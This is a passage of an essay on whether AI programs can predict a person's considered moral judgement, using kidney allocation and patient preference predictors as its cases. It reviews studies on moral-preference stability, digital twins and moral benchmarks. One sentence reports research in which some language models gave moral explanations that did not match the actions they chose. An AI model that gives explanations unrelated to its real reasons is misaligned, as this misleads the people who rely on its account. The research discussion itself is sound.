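Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg don't commit themselves to a formula. One simple option is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. It gives each patient a score, and the difference between the two scores determines how likely the surgeon is to choose one over the other. If *w* is the weight he gives to a feature, the difference is

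*z* = the sum, over all features, of *w* × (A's value − B's value).

This *z* is the log odds of choosing A, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. The probability of choosing A is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If *z* is zero, the surgeon is equally likely to choose either patient. A program fits the model by searching for the weights that make his actual choices most probable.

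Suppose his answers about hundreds of imaginary patients imply weights of 0.1 for each extra year of life and 0.2 for each year on the waiting list, so a year of waiting counts as much as two years of life. Patient A would gain ten more years of life from the kidney than patient B but has waited three fewer years. The weights and the effect of his liking for B are invented.

| Influence | Effect on the log odds of choosing A | Running total | Chance of choosing A |
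|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more life-years, at 0.1 each | +1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Three fewer waiting years, at 0.2 each | −0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Liking for B at 3 a.m. | −1.0 | −0.6 | 35% |

On the medical facts and waiting times alone, the surgeon has a 60 per cent chance of choosing patient A. At 3 a.m. he remembers that patient B always asks after his children, and his liking for B lowers that chance to 35 per cent, so he will probably choose B. If he doesn't think his liking for B should count, removing its effect makes A the likely choice again.

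The program doesn't need to measure how much he likes B, because it learned from his answers about hypothetical patients, whom he had no chance to grow fond of. This is an advantage of the hypothetical cases that Rawls wanted to exclude. Their drawback is that someone who answers questions about imaginary patients during a lunch break is calm but may not be thinking very hard.

A prediction that the surgeon has a 60 per cent chance of choosing A is weak, and it could mean two things. He might choose A on six occasions out of ten, in which case he may be close to undecided even after calm reflection. Or he might have a firm preference that the program can't identify with more confidence, and more of his answers could improve the prediction.

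Adding up fixed weights is also too simple, as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg insist. Many people think that a patient's children are a reason to give her a kidney, but not if she has a conviction for child abuse. A model can allow for this with an extra term. If each child adds 0.3 to a patient's score, the extra term subtracts 0.9 from the score of a mother of three who has the conviction. A short time on the waiting list may also count less against someone whose doctors diagnosed her late. Every such exception needs more data, and nobody can list them all in advance.

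The ten life-years are uncertain too. Ten might be the average for a patient with an even chance of gaining twenty years or none, and a surgeon could reasonably prefer a patient who was sure to gain eight. The program has to preserve such caution but correct plain errors about probability, and it may be hard to tell the caution from the errors.

### Removing bias, ignorance and confusion

The simplest way to prevent a bias is to hide the feature that causes it. If the surgeon doesn't know which imaginary patient is black, the patient's race can't directly affect his answer. But other features can reveal it. In many cities a postcode is a good clue to race and wealth, so a model that uses postcodes may favour white patients even if race isn't one of its inputs.

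Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest measuring the bias that remains. Suppose a program compares black and white patients who are otherwise alike and picks the white patient 56 per cent of the time. The log odds are then about 0.24, and subtracting 0.24 from white patients' scores brings the figure back to 50 per cent. Someone has to record the patients' race for this, because the people who check the program need that information even if the program ranks patients without it.

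Researchers could correct for ignorance by testing how much participants know, or by giving some of them more information than others. If the surgeon stops passing over former drinkers once he has seen the true success rates, his earlier choices depended on a mistake about those rates. The program could then predict his choices from the weight he gives each factor after learning the facts.

Confusion is harder to detect. To look for it, researchers could describe patients to the surgeon by three features, then six, then nine. Suppose he gives smoking great weight when he sees nine features but little when he sees three. He may have been overwhelmed and relied on one simple feature. Or smoking may matter more to him in combination with one of the added features, in which case correcting the difference would replace his judgement with a cruder one. A researcher could ask him to explain the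 difference, but people often invent reasons afterwards.

Without these corrections, a program predicts only what the surgeon usually says. The corrections were the least developed part of the method in 2021. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg called them rough suggestions and wrote that they had not tested them all.

### What agreement and disagreement tell the surgeon

The surgeon should be more confident when the program agrees with him and should pause when it disagrees. How much weight he gives to either should depend on how often he and the program are right, meaning that they pick the patient he would choose on reflection.

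Suppose there are always two candidates, he is right on 70 nights out of 100, the program is right on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 62 nights and be right on 56 of those, so agreement raises his chance of being right from 70 to 90 per cent. On the 38 nights when they disagree, he will be right on only 14, so disagreement lowers his chance to 37 per cent.

If ten minutes with the charts and a colleague would lead the surgeon to the right patient on nine out of ten of those nights, he would be right on about 90 nights out of 100 overall. If he can't spare ten minutes, he would do better on these numbers to accept the program's choice, which is right on 24 of the 38 nights. But a surgeon who always does this when he is short of time is in effect letting the program make the most urgent decisions.

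The numbers change if he and the program make the same mistakes. Suppose he tends to favour patients who resemble him, and also did so in his answers about imaginary patients. The program will have learned the same preference, so its agreement will reassure him when it should not. If it shares all his mistakes, it will never disagree with him and he will learn nothing from it.

Choosing before he sees the program's answer is safer for him, because the volunteers who treated sick aliens copied bad advice less often when they answered first.

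He may also want to know what other people would choose. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the public has some right to have its values represented in public hospitals because it pays for them. They propose combining models of many individuals, corrected in the same way, and call the general scheme "artificial improved democracy".

There is no settled way to combine the predictions for different people, and the choice of method can decide who gets the kidney. Suppose 60 people each have a 55 per cent chance of choosing patient A over patient B, and another 40 each have a 5 per cent chance. If each person's likelier choice counts as one vote, A wins by 60 to 40. If the program averages the chances instead, A gets 35 per cent and B wins.

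### An advisor that starts from stated principles

Giubilini and Savulescu had proposed a different kind of helper four years earlier, an artificial moral advisor. Its user would supply moral criteria, and the advisor would gather the relevant facts and recommend whatever best met those criteria. For example, someone who wants to protect the environment may not know which bin leads to a recycling plant, and the advisor could find out. It could also rank options by how well they fit the user's values.

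The proposed advisor is a practical version of Firth's ideal observer. It would be consistent and unaffected by emotion, and it would favour nobody unless its user told it to. Firth's observer makes absolute judgements, but the advisor's conclusions would always depend on its user's beliefs. For example, it could tell a vegetarian where to eat, given her principles. To prevent misuse, experts would build in some basic limits, such as never recommending theft or killing.

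In the surgeon's case, the main difference is where the weights come from. The advisor would ask him how much life-years and waiting time should count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would infer this from his choices, because they doubt that people can report their weights accurately. But if a user has no moral theory, the advisor could also infer rules from the user's answers to questions.

The two approaches could give different advice about the same kidney. Suppose the surgeon says that past drinking should not count, but his choices consistently penalise former drinkers. The advisor would ignore the drinking, while a model of his choices would count it unless he recognised it as a bias and asked for its removal. Neither his principle nor his pattern of choices is automatically his considered judgement. He might decide that the choices were prejudiced, or that he stated the principle too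 hastily and does think drinking matters. Reflective equilibrium allows him to revise either one, but he has to do the reflecting himself, which is hard at 3 a.m.

Giubilini and Savulescu expect the advisor's more surprising recommendations to prompt this kind of reflection. If a user asks to be as altruistic as possible, the advisor may recommend that she give away half her income. She might then decide to give a third, or conclude that her principle was too demanding. A hospital could prompt the same reflection in its surgeon during the day by showing him what his stated principles imply for last year's patients. He could then settle the conflict over drinkers before the next donor dies.

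They also suggest combining the advisor with sensors that detect when its user's bodily state might distort a decision, though for the surgeon a clock might work nearly as well. One study they cite linked low blood sugar to aggression between spouses, but that is far from showing that a sensor could recognise a bad moral judgement.

Both proposals need values that stay stable long enough for someone to record them. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, doubt that people have a fixed set of values, because what people value changes with time and context. If they are right, the surgeon would have to update his program regularly, because its prediction would reflect only the values he held when he last gave it answers.

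## How well considered judgements have been predicted

Researchers cannot check a program's prediction of the surgeon's considered judgement, because he may never make that judgement. They have instead tested predictions of things they can observe, such as the answer a person gives after a few more minutes, the answer they give most often, or the treatment they choose in a questionnaire. Programs predict some of these fairly well, but none is the same as a considered judgement.

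### Quick answers and slower ones

Evans and colleagues made the most direct attempt to predict considered judgements in 2018. Slow judgements are hard to collect in large numbers, so they combined a few with many quick ones. They hoped that a program could learn when a person's first guess is a good guide to their later answer.

Their volunteers estimated quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They also judged statements by American politicians, which they could check online. For each estimate, they had 15 seconds to say how likely the statement was to be true. They could change their answer during the next minute, and again during the three minutes after that. For the political statements, they had 30 seconds, then 90, then six minutes. More than 800 people gave over 26,000 answers.

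The programs had to predict a particular person's final answer to a particular question. Evans and colleagues scored them by the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the ones people gave, so lower scores were better. If a program predicted 0.7 and the person said 0.9, the squared error was 0.04.

| Prediction | Error on estimates | Error on political statements |
|---|---|---|
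| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best program, trained on all the available slow answers | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best program, with 97% of slow answers removed from training | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| People's average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The best program reduced the error by 29 per cent on estimates, but by only 10 per cent on political statements. It pooled everyone's answers to a question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. It therefore predicted what a typical person would say, which is of limited use to a surgeon who wants to know what his own answer would be.

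The quick answers did help, since a program that learned almost entirely from them did clearly better on estimates than one that always said 50 per cent. Predicting the true answer with full confidence did worse than always saying 50 per cent, because people are often unsure or wrong.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unsuitable. The volunteers' final answers differed less from their first ones than expected. Half of the volunteers answered no more than about five questions of each kind, so it was hard to tell real differences between volunteers from luck. There were also fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for a program to learn from a question's wording whether people would find it hard. The programs also had to predict most answers without the same person's first answer to that question, which Evans and colleagues had removed. A hospital could avoid this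 last problem, because the surgeon could tell his program which patient he is inclined to choose.

Language models have since made the wording much less of an obstacle. In 2018 the researchers found it difficult to train such models on so few questions, but a current model has already learned from a very large amount of text, so it can often judge whether a political statement is true and whether people would find it confusing. This should help, since the last row of the table shows that knowing the truth and allowing for people's usual doubts would have beaten every program on political statements.

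A better model can't make up for the other problems. Five answers reveal little about a person, and volunteers who hardly change their minds provide little evidence of how reflection changes minds. Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Evans's group, says on its *Predicting Slow Judgments* web page that the site used to collect the answers is discontinued.

Even the slowest answers took at most eight minutes, and they concerned facts. The researchers also asked scientists how useful various papers would be for their own research, a question closer to values, but too few volunteers answered.

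### The same kidney choices on different days

A program can learn someone's moral judgements only if those judgements are stable enough. Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators have tested this stability for the kidney method. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people 60 pairs of imaginary patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise the pairs. The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

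Some pairs were easy, and people chose the same patient at least 99 per cent of the time. One of the hard pairs in the second study was this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Hours of work a week afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Patient A received 53 per cent of all choices. Individual participants also departed from their own usual choice about 14 per cent of the time on average. Boerstler and colleagues put this instability at around 10 to 18 per cent for controversial pairs across the two studies. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

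People seem to have changed their answers mostly when the decision was close, and not mainly out of carelessness. For the pair above, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. They also changed their answers more often when a model of their choices gave the two patients similar scores.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for millions of possible pairs. In the second study, two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73 per cent. A model of the surgeon from Monday might therefore match his Friday model only slightly better than a colleague's model would. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the surgeon, because the models of different people were fitted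 to all of each person's sessions, whereas the single-session models were fitted to only 60 answers each. Even for an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs, so more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person may come from too little data.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. The patients in each pair now differed in up to eight features, and people changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often when several features favoured each patient than when all but one favoured the same patient.

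Keswani and colleagues found that people whose answers and fitted models both changed a lot (the unstable group) were harder to predict than people for whom both stayed stable. When they trained a separate model for each person on that person's own choices, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, a language model that they trained on everyone's choices together, but GPT-2 made more errors for every group. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, so its results don't show what current language models can do. Predictions for the unstable group mostly got worse as people answered more questions after the training.

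Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and stopped reading carefully, in which case a hospital should give more weight to their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues say choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

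The participants in both experiments were members of the public. A surgeon who has thought about such choices for twenty years may be more consistent, but these studies did not test that.

### The best possible score

Suppose someone gives their usual answer 85 per cent of the time, and nothing reveals in advance when they will give a different one. A program that always predicts the usual answer will match a new answer 85 per cent of the time. No program can do better, even with more computing power, because the remaining mismatches come from variation in the person's own answers.

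Real programs also get some of the usual answers wrong. Let *s* be how often the person gives their usual answer, and *a* how often the program identifies it correctly. The program matches a fresh response if it is right about the usual answer and the person gives it, or if it is wrong and the person happens to depart from it. The chance of a match is therefore

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*).

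If *s* is 85 per cent and *a* is 90 per cent, the chance is 78 per cent. A program that scores 78 per cent may look mediocre, even though it identifies the usual answer 90 per cent of the time.

People match their own answers less often than the best program would match them. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 85 per cent of the time, a program that always predicts that answer will be right 85 per cent of the time. Two of the person's own answers agree only if both are usual or both are unusual, which has a probability of 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 per cent. Researchers often divide a program's accuracy by this kind of self-agreement, which makes the best possible score in this example 114 per cent rather than 100 per cent.

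A high average may also come mostly from easy cases. If four-fifths of the pairs are easy and a program gets 99 per cent of them right, it can guess at random on the rest and still be right 89 per cent of the time. Such a program would not help a surgeon who wants advice only on close decisions.

A program that always matches a person's usual answer may still fail to predict their considered judgement. Suppose that, with full information and time to reflect, the surgeon would reject his usual answer in one pair out of five. The table compares two imaginary programs, again assuming that he gives his usual answer 85 per cent of the time.

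| Program | Matches a fresh answer | Matches his considered judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts his usual answer perfectly | 85% | 80% |
| Predicts his considered judgement perfectly | 71% | 100% |

A hospital that tested both programs against the surgeon's survey answers would buy the wrong one. Repeating the survey ten times wouldn't prevent this, because combining hurried answers doesn't produce a considered judgement. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the typical answer to a controversial pair took only six or seven seconds.

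A proper test would record the surgeon's first answer, then give him the charts, the true success rates, the strongest objections and enough time, and compare the program's prediction with his final answer. Evans and colleagues' experiment had this general form, but its participants thought about facts for minutes rather than about values for hours.

### Treatment choices for patients who cannot decide

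Families often have to make these predictions. Suppose a woman has had a severe stroke and can't speak, and the doctors ask her husband whether she would want a ventilator. As her surrogate, he is supposed to choose what she would have chosen. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), surrogates often decide under significant emotional strain and with little time. To evaluate a program that predicts her choice, we would have to compare its predictions with his.

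In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) explains the method. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imaginary situations, for instance if a stroke had left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. They then asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 situations.

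*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They were right 79 per cent of the time about treatment in the patient's current state of health, but only 58 per cent of the time about treatment if the patient had dementia. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. A coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the claim is too harsh in general, though it is close to true for dementia.

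*I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that surrogates may not be much more accurate when they have talked with the patient about such decisions, or when they are the patient's officially chosen representative. The conversations do seem to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know, so they may make surrogates more confident but no more accurate.

Some surrogates may assume that the patient agrees with them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they would. This assumption leads to good predictions for couples who think alike, but a husband who would want every possible treatment may wrongly predict that his wife would too.

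The decisions can also do lasting harm to those who make them. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites research in which a third of surrogates for intensive-care patients developed symptoms associated with post-traumatic stress disorder, as did nearly 82 per cent of those who had made end-of-life decisions. The bioethicists David Wendler and Annette Rid published a systematic review of these effects in 2011.

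Rid and Wendler proposed a preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, attitudes and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then estimate what a particular patient would probably want from the answers of people like her. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons.

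In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a version that would meet this objection by training a language model on material by or about the individual patient. They have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

The best evidence so far comes from a simpler program. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, one from information that hospital records would probably contain, and one that added richer information about the person's preferences. They trained each model on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every fifth had been tested.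 The best model's average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three predicted better than the participants' partners did.

The comparison with partners is more informative than the gap between 70.6 and 68 per cent, because the two percentages come from different people answering different questions. Raw accuracy can also mislead: if 65 people in 100 wanted resuscitation, a program that always said yes would be 65 per cent accurate without using any information about them. Partners who answer the same questions about the same people provide a fairer standard. A machine did better than the partners, who would otherwise decide, although they were answering a survey rather than making the decision in an intensive-care unit.

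The program still predicted only an answer to a survey question. A man may say yes to resuscitation because he believes that it nearly always works, as it does on television. He might say no if he had accurate figures and an afternoon to discuss them with his doctor.

People's wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Because this figure counts patients rather than answers, it does not give a maximum accuracy for predictors. But it means that a prediction from either a program or a husband may match what a woman wanted three years ago and not what she would want now.

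Checking predictions for patients who have lost the ability to decide is even harder. Earp and colleagues point out that the patient can't confirm the prediction at the time and may never recover. If she does recover, her illness may have changed what she wants. They think the best substitute is to test programs on imaginary situations with people who can still answer. Where possible, researchers could also question people shortly before they lose the ability to decide, and again if they recover.

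### Language models that imitate particular people

A digital twin is a language model that uses a person's answers to a long interview or survey to predict how that person would answer new questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which twins matched people's survey answers 86 per cent as often as the people matched their own answers when asked again later. It also describes Twin-2K-500, a collection of more than 500 answers from each participant. Twins built from these were right 71.7 per cent of the time, about 88 per cent as often as people matched their own answers.

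If people repeat their own answers 80 per cent of the time, twins that score 86 per cent on the relative scale are right only 69 per cent of the time. Earp and colleagues mention a study, apparently the one by Park and colleagues, as showing an accuracy of about 85 per cent, a figure that is easy to misread as the share of answers the twins got right.

More information about a person doesn't always make a twin more accurate. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested twins on questions about what people would buy at various prices. GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, was right 56 to 57 per cent of the time when given each person's complete survey, and 62 to 63 per cent when given a shorter description that kept what mattered for the task. A surgeon's program might similarly do better with fifty carefully selected examples of his decisions than with ten years of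 his emails.

None of these scores measures whether a twin can predict how a person would answer after learning new facts or hearing an objection. To do that, the twin would need to predict which arguments would persuade the person. If the person never changes their mind in the data, the twin has very little to learn this from.

### Why matching verdicts is a weak test

Tests of language models on moral questions usually compare them with people in general, not with one person. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, such as the views of paid online workers or experts.

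The main problem, in their view, is that nearly all of these tests describe cases in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts, which they compare to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model". Only one of the papers made models find those facts themselves in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more.

The kidney experiments have the same weakness. The participants and the program both see a list of four to eight features for each patient. A surgeon making a real decision at night might hear by phone that one candidate "sounded a bit off" that afternoon. He has to realise that this may mean an infection, which could rule out a transplant, and ask someone to check. A program that always matched his choices between patients described in lists could still fail to recognise that it needed to ask.

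Snoswell and colleagues also object to treating any set of answers as the moral truth, because reasonable people disagree about most difficult cases. This objection is weaker against a program that predicts one surgeon's judgement, because on reflection he would choose A, choose B or remain undecided whether or not his colleagues agreed. The objection applies fully when a hospital combines many people's answers into a single standard, since different ways of combining them can favour different patients.

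Correlation can also overstate how closely a model agrees with people. Suppose people rate the wrongness of four actions as 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 10, and a model rates them as 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is perfect because the model puts the actions in the same order with the same gaps, but it judges each one more harshly than people do. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work that found weak agreement between models and people once researchers looked beyond correlation.

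That paper's own results are more favourable. It finds that models have substantial moral knowledge, and that even some smaller ones perform well on four abilities involved in moral reasoning when researchers question them better, so poor results in earlier tests may partly reflect how researchers asked. But reasoning well about a moral problem is different from predicting what a particular person would conclude. A model might give better reasons than the surgeon and still be wrong about which patient he would choose.

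Asking a model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and classified their explanations on a six-stage scale of moral development. Regardless of their size or how they were prompted, the models overwhelmingly used the language of the top two stages, where people appeal to general principles. Some models gave reasons that did not fit the action they chose. If the surgeon's program did this, it might give him a thoughtful paragraph about fairness that had little to do with why it picked patient B.

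### No test in a real emergency

No study appears to have checked predictions of considered judgement in truly urgent cases. The closest evidence comes from people who had time to fill in a survey. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) faults existing predictors for leaving out the setting and timing of a decision, and discusses how a predictor might support urgent decisions about patients with severe brain injuries.

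A transplant centre could run such a test without influencing anyone's decisions. While a surgeon made his choice at 3 a.m., a program would predict what he would choose with more time, and nobody would see the prediction. Some weeks later, the surgeon would receive the charts without names, mixed with cases from other hospitals, and choose again, taking as long as he liked. The centre could then count how often his later choice matched the program's prediction and how often it matched his choice at 3 a.m. If he recognised a case, he might defend what he had done that night, so the centre would be wise to ask a few colleagues whether his reasons held up.

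One surgeon would not provide enough cases. If he took 20 such calls in a year and the program correctly predicted 16 of his later choices, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 58 and 92 per cent. Many surgeons would have to take part for several years, and the program would probably change in the meantime.

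## What remains of the objection if the predictions are reliable

Suppose a transplant centre ran such a test for several years, and the program matched the surgeons' later choices far more often than their own choices at 3 a.m. did. A supporter of the machine could then reply to the objection like this:

1. Considered judgement is a better guide than hurried judgement.
2. The machine reliably predicts considered judgement, even in urgent cases.
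3. Nobody present can do better in the time available.
4. The objection was about reliability.
5. So the objection fails.

If the first four statements are true, someone whose only objection is that machines are unreliable under pressure has no answer to this argument. But all four are open to doubt. The fourth is doubtful because some people would object even to a machine that never made a mistake.

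### When calm judgement is worse

Considered judgement is usually a better guide than hurried judgement. A surgeon who has read the charts makes fewer mistakes about which patient is fit for an operation, and he chooses more fairly once he has set aside his liking for one of them. As DeVita points out, an action isn't right merely because the people in some data set would judge it right, but the claim here is only that considered judgements go wrong less often than hurried ones.

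Sometimes even that is false. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck thinks things over and decides he has a duty to report Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Then two armed men ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck can't bring himself to tell the truth, says the man is white, and afterwards blames himself for being weak.

A supporter of the reply could say that Huck's calm decision was not a considered judgement, because his upbringing had biased him. But if we remove only the influences that Huck would disown, his belief in slavery stays and his affection for Jim goes. A program that perfectly predicted his considered judgement would have recommended giving Jim up. The first statement therefore holds only for people whose settled principles are sound and who err mainly through haste, tiredness or missing facts. Most transplant surgeons are probably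 like this, though nobody has measured it.

Calm reflection can miss what someone in the room would notice. Suppose a patient refuses a blood transfusion, and an ethicist who reads the transcript the next day finds every answer clear and consistent. The doctor who was there saw the patient glance at his brother before each answer, so she asked the brother to leave and then asked the question again. If the transcript had mentioned the glances, the ethicist would have wanted the brother out of the room too, so the case doesn't show that her quick judgement was better than a fully informed, considered one. But someone has to notice the glances before anyone can write them down, and the doctor may have noticed them only because the scene made her uneasy.

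A different problem for people who decide in advance about their own treatment is that they may misjudge how they will feel. *Affective Forecasting* (Halpern and Arnold, 2008) describes consistent findings in psychology that people predict their future feelings poorly. Halpern and Arnold worry that patients rely on such predictions when they imagine living with a disability, although at the time nobody had directly studied how accurate patients' predictions were.

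A healthy woman of 50, with accurate figures and plenty of time, might conclude that she would never want to live on a ventilator. Ten years later, frightened and on a ventilator, she might want to go on living. Her earlier judgement would have been calm and as well informed as possible, but she made it without knowing what living on a ventilator was like. The Decision Lab's *The Empathy Gap* quotes the behavioural economist George Loewenstein, who wrote that in different emotional states "it is almost as if we are different people".

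Distress isn't a safe guide either. The same woman might beg to die during a bad night and be glad the next morning that nobody obeyed. For choices like hers, neither calm nor distressed judgement automatically deserves priority. The surgeon's case is easier because he isn't predicting his own feelings, though when rested and comfortable he may underrate how much another year of dialysis matters to someone else.

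Slowness is also easy to mistake for quality. Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, reports that language models such as ChatGPT, like people, prefer slow thinkers to equally accurate fast ones. If a hospital asked a language model which of a surgeon's two answers was the considered one, the model might pick the one that sounded more laboured.

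### Checking predictions against judgements nobody made

A program that looks for lung cancer can become better than the radiologists it learned from. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, explain that its training data include early scans in which radiologists saw no cancer, along with later information confirming that it was there, so the program can learn signs they missed. They contrast this with a proposal by Meier and colleagues to train a program on the verdicts of clinical ethics committees. No later test can show that a committee was wrong, so that program could at best match the committee.

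Matching considered judgement may be enough for the reply, since the second statement claims only to predict that judgement, not to improve on it. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that a copy of an ethics committee would be useful when there is no time to convene a real one. They also suggest pooling the verdicts of many committees, which might work better than relying on one, particularly for urgent decisions. But pooling won't correct a mistake that all the committees make.

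They worry more about hard cases. Most people agree that doctors should operate on an unconscious adult if the surgery is painful but very likely to save his life. It is much less clear whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. Their example is Charlie Gard, a British baby whose parents and doctors fought in court over his treatment. A program that learned from easy cases how to weigh suffering against benefit may get the hard ones wrong.

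In an urgent case, nobody has time to form a considered judgement while it still matters, so the transplant centre has to rely on the surgeon's later review. This should work fairly well in the kidney case, because most of what mattered that night is in the charts. The surgeon should not learn how the transplant went before he reviews the decision, because he may then believe that the successful choice was obvious. He may also have changed his mind since that night about what matters.

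Later review is a poor way to check the program's predictions in the pileup case. The notes are incomplete because everyone was busy, so the review misses whatever the physician noticed but didn't write down. The program's prediction might match her later judgement perfectly only because both are based on the same notes.

Predictions can also influence the judgements they are supposed to match. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first held a dollar. The second held three dollars if an AI system had predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only the second.

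In the second of four studies, 42 to 45 per cent of people took only the second box, compared with 15 per cent when a random process had filled it. Although no AI had actually predicted anything, believing that a machine had foreseen their choice was apparently enough to change many people's reasoning about it.

In another study, people played five rounds against a supposed AI that always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although its predictions never changed. This may be partly because people who kept finding the second box empty had good reason to start taking both. A hospital could easily misread a similar rise. If surgeons see the program's predictions and gradually start to follow them, agreement will go up without the program getting any better. When measuring accuracy, the hospital should count only cases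 in which the surgeon chose before seeing the prediction.

### When people know they are training a machine

People may also change their answers while the program is still learning from them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, there were five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people playing for one to six dollars.

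Participants who knew that their responses would train an AI to make proposals changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit themselves. They kept to the new behaviour when they played again, even though they knew that their responses no longer trained anything. DeVita cites this work as a reason to doubt that anyone can easily program a machine to make high-stakes decisions.

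The direction of the change determines whether the finding weakens the reply. A surgeon who knows that his answers will affect real patients might take more care not to penalise former drinkers unfairly, and so come closer to his considered judgement. The effect might also extend to his own choices at work, for better or worse.

Later experiments give some reason to doubt that people reflect more when they train a machine. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three studies in which people training an AI rejected unfair offers, although accepting them would have earned more money both then and later. Treiman, Ho and Kool take this as a sign of intuition, but someone who had thought hard about fairness might also reject the offers.

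In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their responses train an AI but chose not to read how the AI would use those responses. They behaved like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who did read the information rejected unfair offers more often, though they may have differed from the rest to begin with.

If surgeons behave the same way, a program could learn from a mix of careful and ordinary answers with no record of which were which. A hospital could explain the purpose to each surgeon in person, then compare some of the surgeon's answers with what he or she says after an afternoon's reflection. None of these games involved a patient, so the effect on surgeons might be larger, smaller or absent.

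### Facts that never reach the machine

The person on duty may know something that isn't in the program's records, so the third statement, that nobody present can do better in the time available, may be false.

Suppose that on 80 nights out of 100 the records contain everything relevant, and the program picks the patient the surgeon would choose on reflection. On the remaining 20 nights, the records lack a fact that makes the other patient the right choice. If the surgeon learns it by phone on ten of those nights and overrules the program, the right patient gets the kidney on 90 nights. But he will also hear things that only seem important. If these lead him to overrule the program on ten of the nights when it was right, the total falls back to 80, the same as if the program had decided alone.

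If the predictions are reliable, the person present can do better than the program only if he knows a fact the program wasn't given and can tell that it matters. When the decision is who gets a kidney, someone can often enter the missing fact and have the program rank the patients again.

The pileup is a harder case. DeVita doubts that anyone can describe a scene like that as data while it keeps changing, and a physician who stops to describe the room to a computer isn't treating the people in it. The third statement may well be true of the surgeon in his bedroom but not of the physician in the pileup case.

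### Whose judgement, and which weights

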